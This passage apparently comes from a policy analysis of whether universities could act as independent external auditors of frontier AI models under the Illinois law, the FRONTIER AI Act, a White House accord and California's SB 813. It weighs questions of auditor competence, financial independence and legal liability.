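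The Illinois law is the only one of the five measures that already requires developers to have an outside audit. Kalkar and colleagues report that the audit covers catastrophic risks and that the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. A university group might be competent to assess one risk, such as biological weapons, but would probably need partners to cover the rest. Free model credits could also raise doubts about the group's financial independence.

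The FRONTIER AI Act would have the US Department of Commerce license evaluators. Assessments every six months would suit a permanent organisation better than a research group with a three-year grant. A separate federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. A university's lawyers would probably welcome this protection, but it would remove one of the penalties for giving false assurance.

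A university could qualify as the "independent external auditor or evaluator" described in the White House accord. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and it lets each company choose its own evaluator, an arrangement that worked badly for credit ratings.

A university may also find it harder than a small non-profit to show that it is independent. Its medical school could have no ties to a developer while its computer science department takes the developer's grants and its endowment owns the developer's shares. SB 813 allows an academic institution to apply, so California's agency will have to decide whether to judge the independence of the research group or of the whole university.
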